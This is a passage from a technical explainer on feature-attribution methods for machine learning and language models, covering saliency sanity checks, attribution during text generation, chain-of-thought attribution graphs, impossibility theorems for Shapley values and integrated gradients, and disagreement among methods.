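The first test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. At each stage, the researchers recomputed the map of important pixels and compared it with the original. Scrambling the weights erases what the network learned about birds or shoes, so a map that explains that learning should change completely.

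The second test scrambles the training labels instead of the network. The researchers trained their models until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the scrambled labels, but such models learn no real connection between images and labels. If their maps look like those of properly trained models, the maps can't be explaining that connection.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it sends the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging methods by eye because an outline of a bird looks to a person like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

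Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The maps still showed the outline of the bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers, but the positive and negative scores had changed places at random. The cause is the multiplication by the input in the formula. Take a row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 5 and 4, a baseline of zeros, and a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

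| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Scores with weights 1, −2, 3, −1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | −4 |
| Scores with weights −2, 1, −1, 2 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 8 |

The black pixels get a score of zero whatever the model's weights are, so the bright shape stays visible. Only the signs and sizes of the other pixels' scores contain information about the model.

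*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, by Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), tests whether this carries over to language. They trained a BERT model to classify film reviews, scrambled its layers one after another, and computed integrated gradients each time. The similarity between the old and new scores fell to about zero, with or without multiplying by the input. They explain that embeddings have no visible shape like the outline of a bird, and that adding up the numbers for each token lets positive and negative values cancel.

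They conclude that the findings for images don't transfer directly to text, but part of the contrast comes from their choice of measures. For images they emphasise a measure of visual similarity, which stays high when an outline survives, whereas for text they use cosine similarity, which takes the signs into account. When they applied the same rank correlation to both, it fell to about zero each time. The experiments therefore show that integrated gradients respond to the weights on text, but not that they respond more on text than on images.

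Passing the scrambled-model test is only weak evidence that the scores are right. A method that produced random scores from the model's weights would also pass, because new weights would give new scores. Ablation and Shapley values should pass almost automatically, since they are computed from the model's outputs, which scrambling changes. The test is most useful for rejecting methods that send a modified signal backward through the network.

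Even when a method fails, the test images may be more to blame than the method, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). If a picture contains one object on a plain background, both a trained and a scrambled network may produce a map of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains the model to name only one of them. Only the trained model's maps then focus on the relevant object. With these pictures, guided backpropagation passes as well as the plain gradient does.

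The same applies to text. A long review with one planted name is a harder test than a three-word prompt because it contains many more irrelevant words that a method could wrongly highlight.

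## When the model's earlier output becomes its input

A generative language model predicts each word from the prompt and the words it has already generated. If it writes "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", the word "golf" is part of its input by the time it generates "cooking". A detail in the prompt can therefore influence "cooking" directly, or indirectly by making the model write "golf" first, which changes what is likely to come later.

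### With the prefix in place and without it

Let *x* be the prompt, *x*′ the same prompt with one feature replaced by its baseline, and *c* the generated prefix, meaning the words the model has already written. The effect of the feature on the next token *y*ₜ, with the prefix held fixed, is

$$\log p(y_t\mid x,c)-\log p(y_t\mid x',c)$$

If the model instead writes the whole continuation afresh, the prefix can vary too. The probability of *y*ₜ is then an average over every prefix the model might have written:

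$$p(y_t\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,p(y_t\mid x,c)$$

In free generation, the effect is log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*′). Replacing the feature changes both factors in the sum, whereas with a fixed prefix it changes only the second.

The two effects can differ a lot. Imagine a model that lists two hobbies, of which the first is always golf or painting and only the second can be cooking (the numbers are invented):

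| | Dave | Sarah |
|---|---|---|
| First hobby is golf | 80% | 20% |
| First hobby is painting | 20% | 80% |
| Cooking comes second, after golf | 10% | 10% |
| Cooking comes second, after painting | 40% | 40% |
| Cooking comes second, overall | 16% | 34% |

When the list already contains "golf", the name gets a score of log(0.10/0.10) = 0 for cooking. Yet the model mentions cooking more than twice as often for Sarah, entirely because it starts her lists differently.

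A score for the complete text captures this effect. The model gives the exact list "golf, cooking" a probability of 0.08 for Dave and 0.02 for Sarah, a difference of 1.39 in log probability, all of which comes from the term for "golf". The mistake is to treat the score for one later word as a measure of how often the model mentions that word.

The same caution applies to Dave, the lawyer in Palm Coast, because his scores for "cooking" are calculated with "playing golf, hiking, and" kept fixed. The golf and hiking columns add up to 1.37, so the model is about four times as likely to produce that pair of hobbies for Dave as for the baseline person, but the calculation starts both lists with that pair. The scores therefore don't show whether Dave's name and pronoun make cooking rarer when the model writes the whole list itself.

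To find that out, a researcher would have to let the model write. They could sample 1,000 continuations for men and 1,000 for women, spread over many matched names, and count how many mention cooking, using a word list chosen beforehand. If about 20 per cent do, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, or 11 points with only 100 continuations per group. Comparing one continuation for Dave with one for Sarah would show very little, because single outputs can differ even when the prompt doesn't. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) makes this point and compares distributions of sampled outputs instead.

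Fixed-text scores may still give some indication of how the model would respond when generating freely. Shilpika and colleagues force the model to repeat its original response to compute their scores. In a separate test, they replaced each prompt token with likely alternatives and let the model respond again. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero tended to produce more varied responses and fewer exact copies of the original. But they used only seven prompts and small models, and counting exact copies doesn't identify which part of the content changed.

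Sampling also lets researchers measure the two routes separately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change in the prompt into a direct and an indirect part. Starting from Sarah, the researcher measures the direct effect by putting Dave's prompt in front of lists the model began for Sarah, and the indirect effect by keeping Sarah's prompt and adding the beginnings the model wrote for Dave. In the invented example, the direct effect on cooking is zero and the indirect effect is −18 percentage points. Here the two add up to the total effect, but they may not if, for example, the name matters only after "golf".

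### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that researchers state which of these questions they are asking. An "Attribution Contract" specifies five things: the score to explain (such as a logit or a log probability), what stays fixed, the piece of output in question, the process that generates it, and the features that may receive credit. These are three of the contracts for models that write from left to right, applied to Dave's hobbies:

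| Contract | Output to explain | What stays fixed | What may receive credit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "cooking" | nothing | prompt and prefix | Which earlier words helped predict "cooking"? |
| Prompt-conditioned | "cooking" | "playing golf, hiking, and" | prompt | Which details about Dave matter, given the list so far? |
| Span-level | the whole list | the whole list | prompt | Which details make this exact list likely? |

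Each column of the Palm Coast table falls under the prompt-conditioned contract. The sampling experiment fits none of the three, and Nguyen notes that generating a new text falls under a different contract.

Confusing the first two contracts leads to what Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*, treating scores for the model's own words as if they measured the prompt's influence. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". "Le chien est" helps to predict "noir" because it shows that an adjective should come next, so a high score for those words is correct under the local contract. This doesn't mean that "black" hardly mattered. If a summary contains an invented fact, the same mistake could lead a developer to adjust how the model generates text when the cause is a passage in the source document.

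Nguyen computed integrated gradients for a model's answers to 120 factual questions to see how much attribution the prefix can receive. Counting positive and negative scores alike, the model's own words received 29 per cent of the total, the question 25 per cent, the system prompt 10 per cent, and formatting tokens, especially the marker at the start of the text, 36 per cent. These shares depend on the task, and the prefix would probably receive a larger share in a long essay than in these answers, which had at most 16 tokens.

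Hiding the prefix's scores doesn't correct for this. When Nguyen held the prefix fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the first, and the two shared on average only 56 per cent of their top five tokens. Under the local contract, integrated gradients blend in the prompt and the prefix together from a blank baseline. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, the prefix is complete from the start, so the method measures each prompt token's effect in a different context.

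The choice of score also matters. Rankings based on the token's probability and on its log probability had a correlation of only 0.47. Plain gradients would give identical rankings, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by the probability. Integrated gradients add up gradients from many points, and the probability differs between points, so the rankings can differ.

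### When the scores don't add up

Nguyen also measured the gap between the sum of the mixture-of-experts model's scores and the actual change in the target, as a percentage of that change. When the router chose experts afresh at every point, the median gap over 60 questions was 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200.

More steps don't reliably help because the output can jump each time the router switches a token to another sub-network. If a function stays at 0 for the first half of the path, then jumps to 1 and stays there, its gradient is 0 on both sides of the jump. Integrated gradients therefore add up to 0 however many steps they use, although the output has changed by 1.

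Making the router keep its choices for the real text reduced the median gap to 37 per cent with 50 steps and 17 per cent with 200. However, the scores then describe a modified model, which at the blank baseline uses sub-networks chosen for text that isn't there. Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, the model trained on text with missing parts, which has no such router. Its gap mostly shrank as the number of steps grew, and one version reached 13 per cent with 2,048 steps. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the cause.

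Scores with a large gap can still rank words usefully. On the mixture-of-experts model, deleting tokens in order of their scores worked better than deleting them in random order for 91 per cent of the targets, and restoring them in order of their scores worked better for 78 per cent. The size of the gap was only weakly related to success in these tests. But when a set of scores is incomplete, an analyst can't treat each score as a share of the change in the output.

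### Tracing influence from sentence to sentence

Models often answer hard questions by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The prompt may then affect the final answer almost entirely through those steps. Walker and Ewetz, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise existing methods for keeping only the prompt's direct scores and discarding the scores of earlier generated text. Their method, CAGE, builds a graph from both. This graph connects pieces of text, usually sentences, unlike the attribution graphs that connect a model's internal features.

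Take a prompt with two facts, "Ann has three boxes of four pens" and "She gives away five pens". The model writes "Three times four is 12", then "12 minus 5 is 7", then "Ann has 7 pens left". CAGE works as follows:

1. An ordinary attribution method, such as ablation, scores every earlier sentence for its effect on each generated sentence.
2. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its total, so that the weights in a row add up to 1.
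3. It follows all routes from the final sentence back to the prompt, multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the results.

Here are invented scores for the example, with the weights after the arrows:

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "Three times four is 12" | 2.0 → 1.0 | −0.5 → 0 | | |
| Step 2: "12 minus 5 is 7" | 0.4 → 0.1 | 1.6 → 0.4 | 2.0 → 0.5 | |
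| Step 3: "Ann has 7 pens left" | 0 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 2.4 → 0.8 |

Step 1 depends only on Fact 1. For Step 2, Fact 1 has a direct weight of 0.1 and gains 0.5 × 1.0 through Step 1, for a total of 0.6, and Fact 2 has 0.4. For Step 3, Fact 1 gets 0.1 × 1.0 through Step 1 and 0.8 × 0.6 through Step 2, for a total of 0.58. Fact 2 gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. A method that used only the direct scores would give Fact 1 a score of 0 for Step 3, even though the problem can't be solved without it.

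If *W* is the matrix of weights and *I* the identity matrix, one formula does this for all sentences at once:

$$Y=W(I-W)^{-1}=W+W^2+W^3+\dots$$

*W* contains the direct links, *W*² contains the routes with two links, and so on. The paper also gives a shorter sum that, taken literally, allows only one intermediate sentence per route. That sum would give Fact 1 a weight of 0.18, because it omits the route through both Step 1 and Step 2.

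Making each row add up to 1 keeps the numbers stable, and in a small test the method did worse without this rule. But it also hides how strongly a sentence depends on the text before it. A sentence that hardly depends on earlier text, with raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01, gets weights of 0.67 and 0.33, as if it depended on that text completely. Because all the credit must end up in the prompt, the graph can't show what the model would have written anyway. If it traced "golf" back to the details about Dave, it would divide all the credit among them even if the model wrote "golf" for everybody.

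### The deletion tests

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE by deleting prompt sentences in order of their scores and recording how quickly the original output became improbable. They applied CAGE to five attribution methods and compared each result with the same method using only direct scores. They used two datasets, one with questions that require several pieces of information and one that asks the model to repeat some facts from a list. With two 8-billion-parameter models and two ways of summarising the results, this made 40 comparisons. CAGE did better in all 40, by 11 per cent on average and by 30 per cent at most.

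The direction of the result is convincing, but the 40 wins are weaker evidence than they seem because the two summaries come from similar deletions on the same examples. Some wins are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, where lower is better. The tables include no random deletion order.

The test's result also depends on which probability it measures. The paper describes it as the probability of the original output. If that includes the intermediate steps, deleting Fact 1 makes "Three times four is 12" improbable, and any method that gives Fact 1 credit scores well. If it covers only the final sentence, with the steps still in place, deleting Fact 1 might change the probability very little.

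The paper's headline gain of 40 per cent comes from a different test, which measures how evenly the scores cover the sentences needed to solve a mathematics problem. A needed sentence counts as covered if its share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get if the needed sentences split the credit equally. In the paper's example, every second sentence is an irrelevant one that the researchers inserted. With three needed sentences and two irrelevant ones, the accepted range is 16.7 to 50 per cent. An uninformative method that scored all five sentences equally would give each 20 per cent and get a perfect result. Part of CAGE's gain could therefore come from spreading the credit more widely.

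*Tokengeist* (2026) provides stronger evidence that indirect influence can be traced, because it checks its results against annotated records of where the content of a reply came from. Its method follows a passage in a model's reply back through the earlier turns of a conversation, step by step. Across four open models, this method found between 82 and 94 per cent of the sources, while ordinary attribution found between 11 and 38 per cent. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images.

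### Is influence between sentences evidence of reasoning?

In the graph for Ann's pens, the weight of 0.5 between Step 1 and Step 2 shows only that "12 minus 5 is 7" becomes less probable without the sentence before it. The graph's path from the facts to 12, then to 7, then to the answer may therefore not match how the model calculated. The model may have taken the 12 from Step 1 and subtracted 5, or it may have worked out 7 from the prompt before writing anything and used Step 1 only as a guide to how Step 2 should begin.

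Multiplying the weights adds another uncertainty. Fact 1 might mainly affect the wording of Step 1, while Step 2 uses only the number in Step 1. The product would still indicate that Fact 1 influenced Step 2, even though none of that influence reached Step 2.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) separate three questions about a chain of thought: how one thought affects another inside the model, how a step changes the range of texts the model might write next, and how the sentences of one fixed text affect each other's probability. Their method addresses only the third, by removing one sentence at a time and measuring how the log probability of every later sentence changes.

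In their results, the model's dependence on the question is high at first, falls, and rises again in the second half of the text. They suggest that the model is checking its answer against the question, but say they still need to confirm this. The later sentences might simply repeat numbers and phrases from the question, which would produce the same pattern.

Copying could also explain part of an indirect effect. Zaman and Srivastava added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and studied cases where the hint changed the answer but the chain of thought seemed not to mention it. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect through the chain of thought was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and often about as large as the direct effect. This is good evidence that the written steps carry some of the hint's influence.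 But a chain of thought that ends by naming an answer would have this effect even if the earlier steps made no difference. Some of the chains of thought also did mention the hint, because the judge model used to detect mentions missed 69 per cent of those that people found.

Changing the content of a step is more informative than deleting it. A researcher could replace 12 with 15 in Step 1 and let the model continue. "15 minus 5 is 10" would show that the model uses the number written in Step 1, while "12 minus 5 is 7" would suggest that it relies on the prompt or on something it has already computed. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, so the researcher would need many continuations for each problem. If the model consistently used the altered number, that would be evidence that the written steps take part in the calculation, but it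 would not show how the network subtracts 5 from 15.

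## Formal results on what the scores can imply

Experiments can show that an attribution method fails on certain models and texts, but not how it does on others. A mathematical proof can cover a whole class of models. Several proofs concern an inference that people make almost automatically from a table of scores, that changing a high-scoring word should change the output in a certain direction.

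### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to infer, from attribution scores alone, how a model's output would change if one feature moved away from its actual value. They cite a real case in which Liu and colleagues analysed clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

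The theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete. The scores add up to the output at the actual input minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.
- The baseline includes some values outside the range that the question is about.
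- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near the actual input that the analyst might ask about, the class contains models that behave that way there and follow simple straight-line rules elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The analyst has to decide between two kinds of model, for example one whose output rises when the feature increases and one whose output falls. They may use any rule for turning scores into an answer, including one that involves chance. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of a right answer over all models of the first kind, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models of the second kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

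$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Guessing by coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always guessing "rises" achieves 1 + 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a total above 1.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as saying that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a property resembling faithfulness. The original statement is more specific and concerns only what a person can infer from complete, linear scores about how the model responds to a change.

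The proof uses models whose output depends on a single feature. Completeness and linearity then make that feature's score equal the output at the actual value minus the average output over the baseline. The question concerns only the model's behaviour near the actual value, but the average also includes more distant values. For any behaviour near the actual value, the output at distant values can therefore be adjusted until the score equals any chosen number. This means that a model that rises near the actual value and one that falls there can have the same score. A rule that uses only the score must treat both models the same way, so if it is right about one with probability *q*, it is right about the other with probability 1 − *q*.

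*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) had already given a simple example of a score with a misleading sign. Take the model *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², a person with *x* = 1, and a population in which *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The person's output is 2 and the population's average output is 0, so *x* has a score of 2. The person's output is already at its maximum, so changing *x* in either direction would lower it, but the positive score might lead someone to think that increasing *x* would raise it.

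### Moving the lawyer to Phoenix

"Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golf in the example of Dave the lawyer, with Seattle and Boston as the baseline cities. To see what such a score leaves open, imagine three models in which only the city affects the probability of "golf":

| | Seattle | Boston | Palm Coast | Phoenix | Score for "Palm Coast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 1.1 |
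| Model B | 2% | 2% | 6% | 1% | 1.1 |
| Model C | 18% | 18% | 6% | 12% | −1.1 |

"Palm Coast" has the same score in models A and B, because Phoenix isn't part of the baseline. But moving the lawyer to Phoenix doubles the probability of golf in model A and cuts it to a sixth in model B. The move has the same effect in models A and C, but their scores have opposite signs. Adding Phoenix to the baseline wouldn't solve the problem, because the score would then be an average over three cities, and many different combinations of values have the same average.

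The theorem formally covers features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues state that features with a limited number of values, if more than a few, could be treated the same way. City names qualify, but a question about swapping "Palm Coast" for the only baseline city would not, because it involves just two values. If the city were the only feature, its score would be the exact effect of that swap. With several features, the score can differ from that effect because a Shapley value averages over many contexts. Under the rule "lawyer or Florida", for example, each word has a Shapley value of 0.5, although replacing either one alone changes nothing.

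Ablation doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but an ablation score contains no more information about Phoenix than the other scores do.

### Are real models better behaved?

The theorem is about the worst case. Even a rule that worked for nearly every trained model would have no guarantee, because the class also contains the models built for the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this and say that training may give real networks structure that makes the scores more informative.

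They offer two kinds of evidence against relying on it. One is a calculation for a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, any complete and linear score at *x* = 1 has the opposite sign to the curve's slope in more than a quarter of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For individual features, they asked whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the output more, and whether small changes noticeably affected the output. They found the true answers by running the networks on altered inputs. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all these tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

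These results show that the problem also occurs in networks not designed as counterexamples. They are less informative about language models, since none of the networks processed text, and a single pixel is a much smaller part of an input than a city name.

The score alone gives no reason to prefer model A to model B. Model B looks unlikely because a language model trained on ordinary text would probably treat Phoenix, another warm city with many golf courses, much like Palm Coast. Anyone who predicts golf in Phoenix for this reason is relying on what they know about Phoenix and training.

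Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, which complete and linear methods can't guarantee. This guarantee is of little use for text, where the smallest possible change replaces a whole token.

### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to define the change of interest and then run the model on it. They work out how many runs this takes when a feature varies continuously. Assume that the output can't change by more than *L* times the change in the feature. The analyst wants to know whether moving the feature by up to *δ* can change the output by at least *ε*, so they try *n* random values and look for a large enough change. This test never reports a dependence that isn't there, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

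$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90 per cent, according to Bilodeau and colleagues.

Questions about text are often easier to answer because the analyst can list the replacements. To test how changing Dave's city affects the model's prediction of golf, the analyst can run the model twice, once with "Palm Coast, FL" and once with "Phoenix, AZ". A claim about warm cities in general would need a larger set of prompts, like the 8,000 about hobbies.

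Attribution can still suggest which change to try. The theorem implies that the suggestion isn't guaranteed to be right, so a low score isn't a good reason to skip an experiment.

### Setting a word and observing it

When features depend on each other, Shapley values also depend on how the absent features are drawn. Drawing them without regard to the features that are present gives different scores from drawing them to fit those features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains the difference in terms of causes. Observing that someone lives in Florida also tells us something about which city they live in, whereas setting the state by typing "FL" into a prompt leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

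Suppose half the people in a population live in "Palm Coast, FL" and half in "Seattle, WA". The model uses only the city, and the target is 2 for Palm Coast and 0 for Seattle. The prompt contains "Palm Coast, FL". In the table, "observing" means drawing an absent feature's value from people who match the features that are present, and "setting" means drawing it from the whole population.

| Features present | Average target, observing | Average target, setting |
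|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| City only | 2 | 2 |
| State only | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of the city** | **0.5** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of the state** | **0.5** | **0** |

The two versions differ in the row for "state only". In the first version, observing "FL" implies that the city is Palm Coast, so the average rises to 2. The city and the state therefore share the credit equally, even though the model's output doesn't depend on the state. In the second version, an analyst sets "FL", and half of the resulting prompts have "Seattle, FL". The average stays at 1, so the city gets all the credit.

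Janzing and colleagues argue that the setting version is correct. They reason that the words in the prompt cause the program's output, however cities and states are related in the world, and that a word the program ignores should get a score of zero. They also compare the two versions on linear models, using a formula for what each score should be, and the setting version has smaller errors. This comparison can't settle the dispute, because the setting version produces that same formula for a linear model.

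The case for observing is strongest when the concern is that one feature stands in for another. Kumar and colleagues discuss redlining, in which lenders disadvantage certain neighbourhoods and thereby the racial groups who live there. If a model's output varies with race because of the neighbourhood, an auditor may want race to receive a score even if the model doesn't use race.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Observing features requires a second model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the scores. Setting them instead means running the original model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

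A second model, which reads only the state, shows how much the scores can depend on those unusual inputs. Its target is 2 for Florida and 0 for Washington, so it gives the same output as the first model for both real addresses. The observing version gives city and state 0.5 each in both models, so its scores don't distinguish them. The setting version gives all the credit to the city in the first model and to the state in the second, but this difference comes entirely from the models' outputs for "Palm Coast, WA" and "Seattle, FL". A real language model may respond to such an address differently from both, for instance by treating the text as unreliable, and its scores for city and state would reflect that response.

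People can exploit this to make a discriminatory model's scores look fair. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic feature combinations that a common Shapley method uses.

Setting is the better choice for supporting the claim that a word in the prompt changed the output, because it corresponds to an experiment that someone can run.

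If two training runs can produce the two models above, attribution will rank the city first for one and the state first for the other, even though both models are equally accurate on real addresses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rely on different ones, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across them.

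### Overlapping and interacting features

The list of features can also affect scores that seem to have nothing to do with it. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature, one that only repeats the information in another, changes the Shapley values of the rest. Return to the two rules about the Florida lawyer, and assume that either the city or the state is enough for the model to treat the place as Florida:

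| Rule | Features | Lawyer | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer *or* Florida | lawyer, place | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lawyer *or* Florida | lawyer, city, state | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 |
| Lawyer *and* Florida | lawyer, place | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lawyer *and* Florida | lawyer, city, state | 2/3 | 1/6 + 1/6 |

Splitting the place into two features lowers the score for "lawyer" under the first rule and raises it under the second, although the model and the prompt stay the same. Two auditors of the same model could therefore reach different conclusions about occupation because one listed the state as a separate feature.

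Interactions between features are a problem for Shapley values even when the features are independent. For a model that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is a sensible measure of its contribution. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model instead multiplies its inputs together, and the inputs are independent and average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output regardless of its size. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.2, the output is 2 and each input scores two thirds.

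This is one reason to prefer log probabilities as a target for language models. If, regardless of the other words, "lawyer" doubles the probability of "golf" and "Florida" triples it, their effects multiply. The effects on the log probability add, so the Shapley values are exactly log 2 and log 3. Taking the logarithm doesn't remove other interactions, such as a word that has an effect only when "lawyer" is present.

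*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares the scores with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features explains an output if their values guarantee it and no smaller part of the set does. A feature is relevant if it belongs to any such set. The paper shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

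An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a model predicts golf for all lawyers, and for other people only if they live outside Florida, with the four combinations equally common. For a lawyer in Florida, "lawyer" guarantees the golf prediction, so "Florida" is irrelevant. But adding "Florida" when no other feature is known lowers the average prediction from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of −1/4. Adding it when "lawyer" is already known changes nothing. The Shapley value of "Florida" is the average of these two changes, −1/8. This value fairly describes how the model treats Floridians overall, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the model predicted golf for this lawyer.

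### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several methods and hope that they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method for the same output, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists judged agreement by comparing the top features, along with the order and signs of those features. All but one thought that the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

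Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, Shapley values, plain gradients and integrated gradients. On a classifier of news texts, they compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten had the same position in both lists. This measure is strict, because moving the last of the 11 words to the top would shift all the others and reduce agreement to zero. Two random rankings of 44 words would agree on about 2 per cent of positions, so the methods probably had something in common. Still, an analyst who treated a method's first few words as the explanation would often get a different explanation by switching methods.

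In a second study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose which to rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement isn't about the model. Two methods may explain different targets, compare the input with different baselines, or alter it in different ways, and then there is no reason for their scores to match. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. They propose four steps for investigating one:

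1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and what they put in place of an absent feature.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with much more computation.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps don't explain it.

In the Captum tutorial, integrated gradients gave "lives" a high score. That score fails the first step because the Shapley values included no score for that word.

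The principle is useful but slightly too strong, because a disagreement between methods can be informative when the analyst knows exactly which choice produced it. For example, ablation and Shapley values can differ even with the same target and baseline, and under the rule "lawyer or Florida" their difference shows that the two words are substitutes.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that attribution methods agree more. This may make a model easier to work with, but agreement isn't evidence that the scores are right. Two complete methods can both give "Palm Coast" a score of 1.1 without settling the question about Phoenix.

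### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey also propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution. The last column applies it to a study of lawyers and golf:

| | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the quantity to explain | Name and version; log probability of "golf" after a fixed text |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display | City and state as one feature; signed scores |
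| 3 | The baseline | The full list of replacement people |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | Setting or observing; whether "Seattle, FL" can occur |
| 5 | The path, or the choice of altered prompts | All possible orders, or 25 random ones |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties the scores have | Complete, but not a measure of single replacements |
| 7 | The amount of computation, random seeds and uncertainty | Spread of the scores over repeated runs |
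| 8 | The result of a sanity check | Scores after scrambling the model's weights |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity; change in the scores after a slight rewording |
| 10 | Known problems that may apply | Overlap between city and state |

The 2023 example of Dave the lawyer would not meet the first and seventh items, because it doesn't name the model or report repeated runs.

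Infidelity, in the ninth item, measures how well the scores predict changes in the target. The analyst replaces random groups of words and adds up the scores of the replaced words. Infidelity is the average squared difference between this sum and the actual change in the target. Under the rule "lawyer or Florida", Shapley values predict a change of 0.5 when one word is replaced and 1 when both are. The actual changes are 0 and 1. If "lawyer", "Florida" and both together are replaced equally often, the infidelity is 0.17 for Shapley values and 0.33 for ablation, which predicts no change in any of these cases. If the test replaces only single words, the infidelity is 0.25 for Shapley values and 0 for ablation, so the better method depends on which changes the analyst wants to predict.

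The checklist covers how a study obtained its scores and how well they perform on general measures, but it has no item for what readers should infer from them, which Bilodeau and colleagues consider crucial to define. A study of golf could add an eleventh item stating the change whose effect the scores are meant to predict, such as moving lawyers from Palm Coast to Phoenix, and the model's measured response to that change.

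## Comparing the scores with the model's internals and its own account

Running a model on a prompt about a lawyer in Phoenix shows what it predicts, but not how it reaches that prediction. It might go from "lawyer" to "golf" directly or by way of "high income". It is fundamentally hard to tell these routes apart using input scores, because two models that reach the same outputs in different ways receive the same scores.

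### Two models with the same answers

Imagine two small models that answer questions about US states. A prompt names a city, Dallas or Oakland, and asks for either the capital or the postal abbreviation of its state. One model stores a separate answer for each of the four combinations, like a lookup table. The other first finds the state and then looks up that state's capital or abbreviation. Both give "Austin" these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

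| | Capital | Abbreviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 80% | 2% |
| Oakland | 4% | 1% |

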